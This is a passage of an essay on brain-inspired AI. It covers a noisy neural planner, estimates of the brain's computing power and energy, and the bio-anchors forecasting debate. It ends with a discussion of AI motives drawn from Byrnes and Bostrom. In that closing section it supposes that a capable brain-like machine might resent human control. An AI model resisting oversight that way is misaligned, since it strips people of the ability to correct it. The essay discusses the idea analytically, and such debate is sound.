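The planner represents each situation as a list of about 1,000 numbers. While exploring, it learns a matrix V, which predicts how each action changes the list, and a matrix W, which works in reverse and estimates which action would produce a given change. To plan a route from s to a goal s*, it repeats two steps:

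a = W(s* − s) + noise

s ← s + Va

Suppose the situations are places on a grid, and the goal is three steps east and four steps north. The difference slightly favours north over east, so without noise the planner would always imagine going north first. With noise it sometimes imagines going east first, so several attempts give it a choice of routes. The second step uses the predicted result instead of a real one, so the planner can work out the entire route without moving.

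Both matrices learn by local rules, without backpropagation, but the team left out much of the biology. The units simply add up their inputs, the map has far fewer dimensions than a brain area has neurons, and the team states that the method doesn't require spiking neurons.

In one test, the planner had to take apart silhouettes made of building blocks. It had learned only from five-block silhouettes but could also take apart eight-block ones, with a success rate close to 100%. With fewer than 20 attempts, it did considerably better than a standard deep reinforcement learning method. It also did better than an earlier version of itself without noise, a comparison that amounts to a removal test on randomness. In another test, finding short routes through a network of points, it examined far fewer points than three conventional search programs and could switch to a new goal without replanning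 from scratch.

However, the conventional programs always found the best routes, while the planner's routes were slightly worse in large networks. The planner can also get stuck behind a U-shaped obstacle, because the way out leads away from the goal. More noise helps it escape but makes it less stable.

The planner supports a middle position. The map and the noise were useful on an ordinary computer, so they aren't merely consequences of living tissue, but the spikes were unnecessary. Local learning would let a small chip learn as it works, but its value is harder to judge because the team compared the planner with other complete methods, not with a copy trained by backpropagation. The tasks are also far simpler than those that language models handle. Graz University of Technology (2026) describes the work as relatively early and says the researchers don't intend it to rival those models.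 They have robots and other low-power devices in mind.

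## What the answer changes: forecasts of computing power and the safety of brain-like AI

The planner from Graz needs little computation because its designers left out the spikes and most of the neurons. Anyone who estimates the computing power needed to match a whole brain must also decide what to leave out, usually with less evidence. The estimates can differ by a factor of billions, depending on which features count as essential.

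### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made one of the most detailed attempts, after consulting more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on two numbers. The main method multiplies three quantities:

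operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith uses a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second. Recordings often give higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells, so Carlsmith relies mainly on calculations from the brain's energy supply. Many older estimates assumed 100 spikes per second, which by itself raises their totals at least a hundredfold. Each spike reaching a synapse is counted as 1 to 100 operations. The lowest total is therefore 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 operations per second, and the highest is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17.

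The number of operations per spike depends on what one thinks a synapse is for. One operation is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. This treats the randomness of release, the gradual rise and fall of the current and the chemistry of the synapse as incidental. The higher figure of 100 leaves room for some of these, including a published estimate of 40 operations for the time course of the current. Both figures assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need at least 10^17 operations per second at one operation per update.

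The neurons also have to "decide" when to fire, and here the choice of model makes an even larger difference. These are Carlsmith's estimates for 100 billion neurons:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | About 10^15 |
| Point neuron with realistic ion channels | 1.2 million | About 10^17 |
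| Seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell | 10 billion | About 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of the same cell, branches included | 10 trillion | Perhaps 10^24 |

The estimate in the row for the seven-layer network, which Beniaguev and colleagues built, is probably much too high. Spieler and colleagues later imitated the same cell with a model that has 8,104 parameters. If that model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, a brain's worth of these cells needs about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second. That is around 600 times less than the estimate in the row, although both models include the effects of the dendrites.

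Chemistry could raise the total much further. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a simulation tracking chemical concentrations would need 10^25 operations per second, and one tracking single molecules 10^43. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain's abilities requires this much computation. Neuropeptides and similar signals act slowly and on many cells at once, so they should add little. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, so giving each of them as much computation as a neuron would only about double the total. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are harder to dismiss because they may need an update every millisecond. Even if they were a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses, they could require as much computation.

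In a 2020 report, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%. He also stressed how little neuroscientists know about how the brain processes information.

Counting parts can also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the same method to an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times per second. Allowing one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, which is 200,000 times fewer, because each arithmetic operation takes many transistors. Groups of neurons may work in a similar way. The activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons can vary along as few as ten independent dimensions, which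 suggests that a program might be able to track just ten numbers instead. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower totals stronger than those for higher ones.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided counting synapses by starting from what a piece of the brain does. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, about ten times per second, and knew from work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 calculations to detect either. So the retina's job takes

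10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 10^14 for the whole brain.

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to changes in brightness, anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith estimated that two artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second to cover a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Some of the gap probably comes from inefficient networks, but some comes from predicting exact spikes instead of detecting edges.

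Scaling up from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's method can therefore give from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the two networks give 10^16 to 10^20.

Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also applies the method to the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier running ten times per second uses about 10^10 operations per second. If matching a person would take 100 times as much, and the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to this task, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that the synapse-based range isn't far too low.

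### Energy

An estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second also determines how much power a brain-like machine seems to need. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses. Sandberg replied that, at the average efficiency of computers then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain's capacity.

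We can repeat the calculation for a current chip. By the specifications used earlier, an Nvidia B200 performs about 2.3 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak and draws 1,000 watts. If the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^13 operations per second, matching it at that efficiency would take about 4 watts, less than a real brain uses. At 10^15 operations per second it would take 430 watts, and at 10^21 it would take 430 megawatts, the output of a power station.

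Sandberg's main point is that the energy an emulation needs may have little to do with the energy needed by an AI designed from scratch. An emulation has to reproduce billions of spikes, but a new design might only have to process the higher-level information that the spikes carry, such as the items on a list. The brain runs on 20 watts, so a system this efficient can exist, but a different system could need much less or much more.

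Physics doesn't narrow the range much. By Landauer's principle, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. But Sandberg cites a model in which a network of neurons loses only about one bit per spike, or 10^11 bits per second for a whole brain. At Landauer's limit, erasing bits at that rate takes less than a billionth of a watt.

### Yudkowsky's objection

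Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 forecast of when AI would become "transformative", meaning roughly as important as the industrial revolution. She had to estimate the computation needed to train an AI system as well as to run it, and training takes far more. In Carlsmith's example, an image network uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but needed about 10^19 to train. Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called biological anchors, of how much computation training would need. One extreme guess was 10^45 operations, an estimate of the total computation in all the animal brains that ever evolved. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the debate that followed, she forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

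In 2021, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected using the brain's computing power to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. They can't infer the third from the brain, because evolution built brains by methods that human designers won't use. Yudkowsky compared the reasoning to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does. That prediction is obviously absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he expected brains and AI systems to use computation just as differently.

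Defenders of these estimates can reply that the estimates only need to give an upper limit. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might learn that 100,000 bricks would certainly be enough, without learning the smallest number needed. Similarly, the brain proves that general intelligence is possible and gives a rough upper limit on the computation it requires.

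I think this reply works, but the bound holds only if somebody has the right program. The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^14 before 2010, and nobody knew what to run on them. The bound also depends on which features are essential, since 10^15 operations per second is enough only if simple models of neurons are good enough. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against using the brain to predict a date.

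### How the forecasts look in 2026

Cotra's middle estimate of 2052 now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to one number unrelated to the brain. Cotra assumed, based mainly on one study of image recognition, that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. At the frontier of AI, efficiency tripled each year. Together with growth in spending and hardware, this made the effective computation available for training grow 10.7-fold per year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, it grew by a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its forecast moved to 2030.

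These growth rates also determine how much the brain estimate matters. Suppose the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the computation a brain does. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold per year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast by about a year. Raising the estimate from 10^15 to 10^21 operations per second, roughly the difference between simple spiking neurons and the seven-layer imitation, shifts it by about six years. At the growth rate Cotra expected, the shift would have been nearly eleven years.

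Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably arrive sooner than the forecast, and progress in algorithms, which he thought nobody could graph, did turn out to be its weak point. But he also expected a new approach to make such calculations irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this hasn't happened so far, and that progress has mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra relied on. The corrected forecast of 2030 is less impressive than it looks, because Crox made it with five more years of data.

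A single B200 exceeds Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so raw arithmetic is no longer the obvious obstacle. Carlsmith assumes plentiful memory, however, and storing 10^14 synapses at four bits each takes 50 terabytes. A B200 would need about six seconds just to move that much data once.

### The circuits behind good motives

All these estimates concern ability. Someone who also cares about a machine's goals may need to account for features of the brain that a forecaster can safely ignore.

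Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the neocortex, and a part that steers. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, determines which outcomes feel rewarding. In humans it includes the circuits behind social instincts, such as sympathy, guilt and the wish for approval. Byrnes doesn't think a machine needs these circuits to be generally intelligent, but expects that understanding them would greatly help people build AI with good motives.

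A small example shows why a test of ability could miss them. Suppose a machine picks whichever action scores highest on

score = own gain + s × others' gain

One action gains the machine 10 but does 30 of harm to other people. Another gains it 8 and harms nobody. If s is 0, the actions score 10 and 8, and the machine takes the harmful one. If s is 0.1, they score 7 and 8, and it takes the harmless one. The machine predicts results and finds the best-scoring action equally well with either value of s. A removal test that measured only prediction and planning would therefore class s as incidental. A builder who keeps only what ability requires would then remove s, the only thing that makes the machine avoid harming people.

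Ability and motive may not be as separate as this in a child. Byrnes suggests that the steering part also directs the neocortex's attention to things such as human speech, so social instincts probably help children learn to talk. An engineer can get much the same effect by choosing the training data.

The main argument for copying the social circuits is again an existence proof. Humans are the only generally intelligent beings we know of, and many of them care about others even when nobody is watching. Nobody has written a complete list of what a good person would do, but a machine that found people's suffering unpleasant might behave well even in situations its designers never thought of.

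The argument against is that the same instincts include jealousy, revenge, hunger for status and loyalty to one's own group. People with great power often use it badly, and a very capable machine might have more power than any person. Human kindness also develops through years of childhood among people of roughly equal strength, whereas a machine that thinks faster than we do and can copy itself would develop in very different circumstances. It might also resent human control, and if it had feelings, its makers might owe it something.

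In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes "social-instinct" AGI, which has human-like drives, from "controlled" AGI, whose designers try to give it the motives they want. The objections above apply most strongly to copying the human drives unchanged. They apply less to studying the drives, because someone who understood the circuits might be able to keep sympathy and leave out jealousy. But that would require a good theory of how the drives work together, and Byrnes expects the instincts to be harder to understand than the neocortex.

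### Bostrom's worry about partial copies

A faithful emulation would partly avoid this problem, since a copy of a kind person's brain should start out with that person's motives. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom worries that emulation research might never get that far. Scanning and modelling brains could first teach engineers enough to build a brain-like AI, which would have the brain's methods of learning without any particular person's character. Its builders might also understand it less well than a system designed from clear principles, because they would have built it partly by imitation. Bostrom therefore thinks that a brain-like AI could be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed without reference to the brain, and that funding emulation research could lead to one sooner.

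Byrnes's account of the brain makes the worry more serious. If the learning part is easier to understand than the steering part, engineers will probably be able to copy the brain's abilities before its motives.

Events since 2014 have made it less urgent. Brain scans contributed little to the strongest AI systems, and researchers still can't reproduce the ordinary behaviour of a worm. A powerful machine based mostly on a partial copy of a brain now seems likely only if current methods stall, or if somebody finds that the neocortex learns by a much better method than backpropagation. In either case, researchers would have to study the social circuits deliberately to understand them in time, because engineers could make the machine capable without them.
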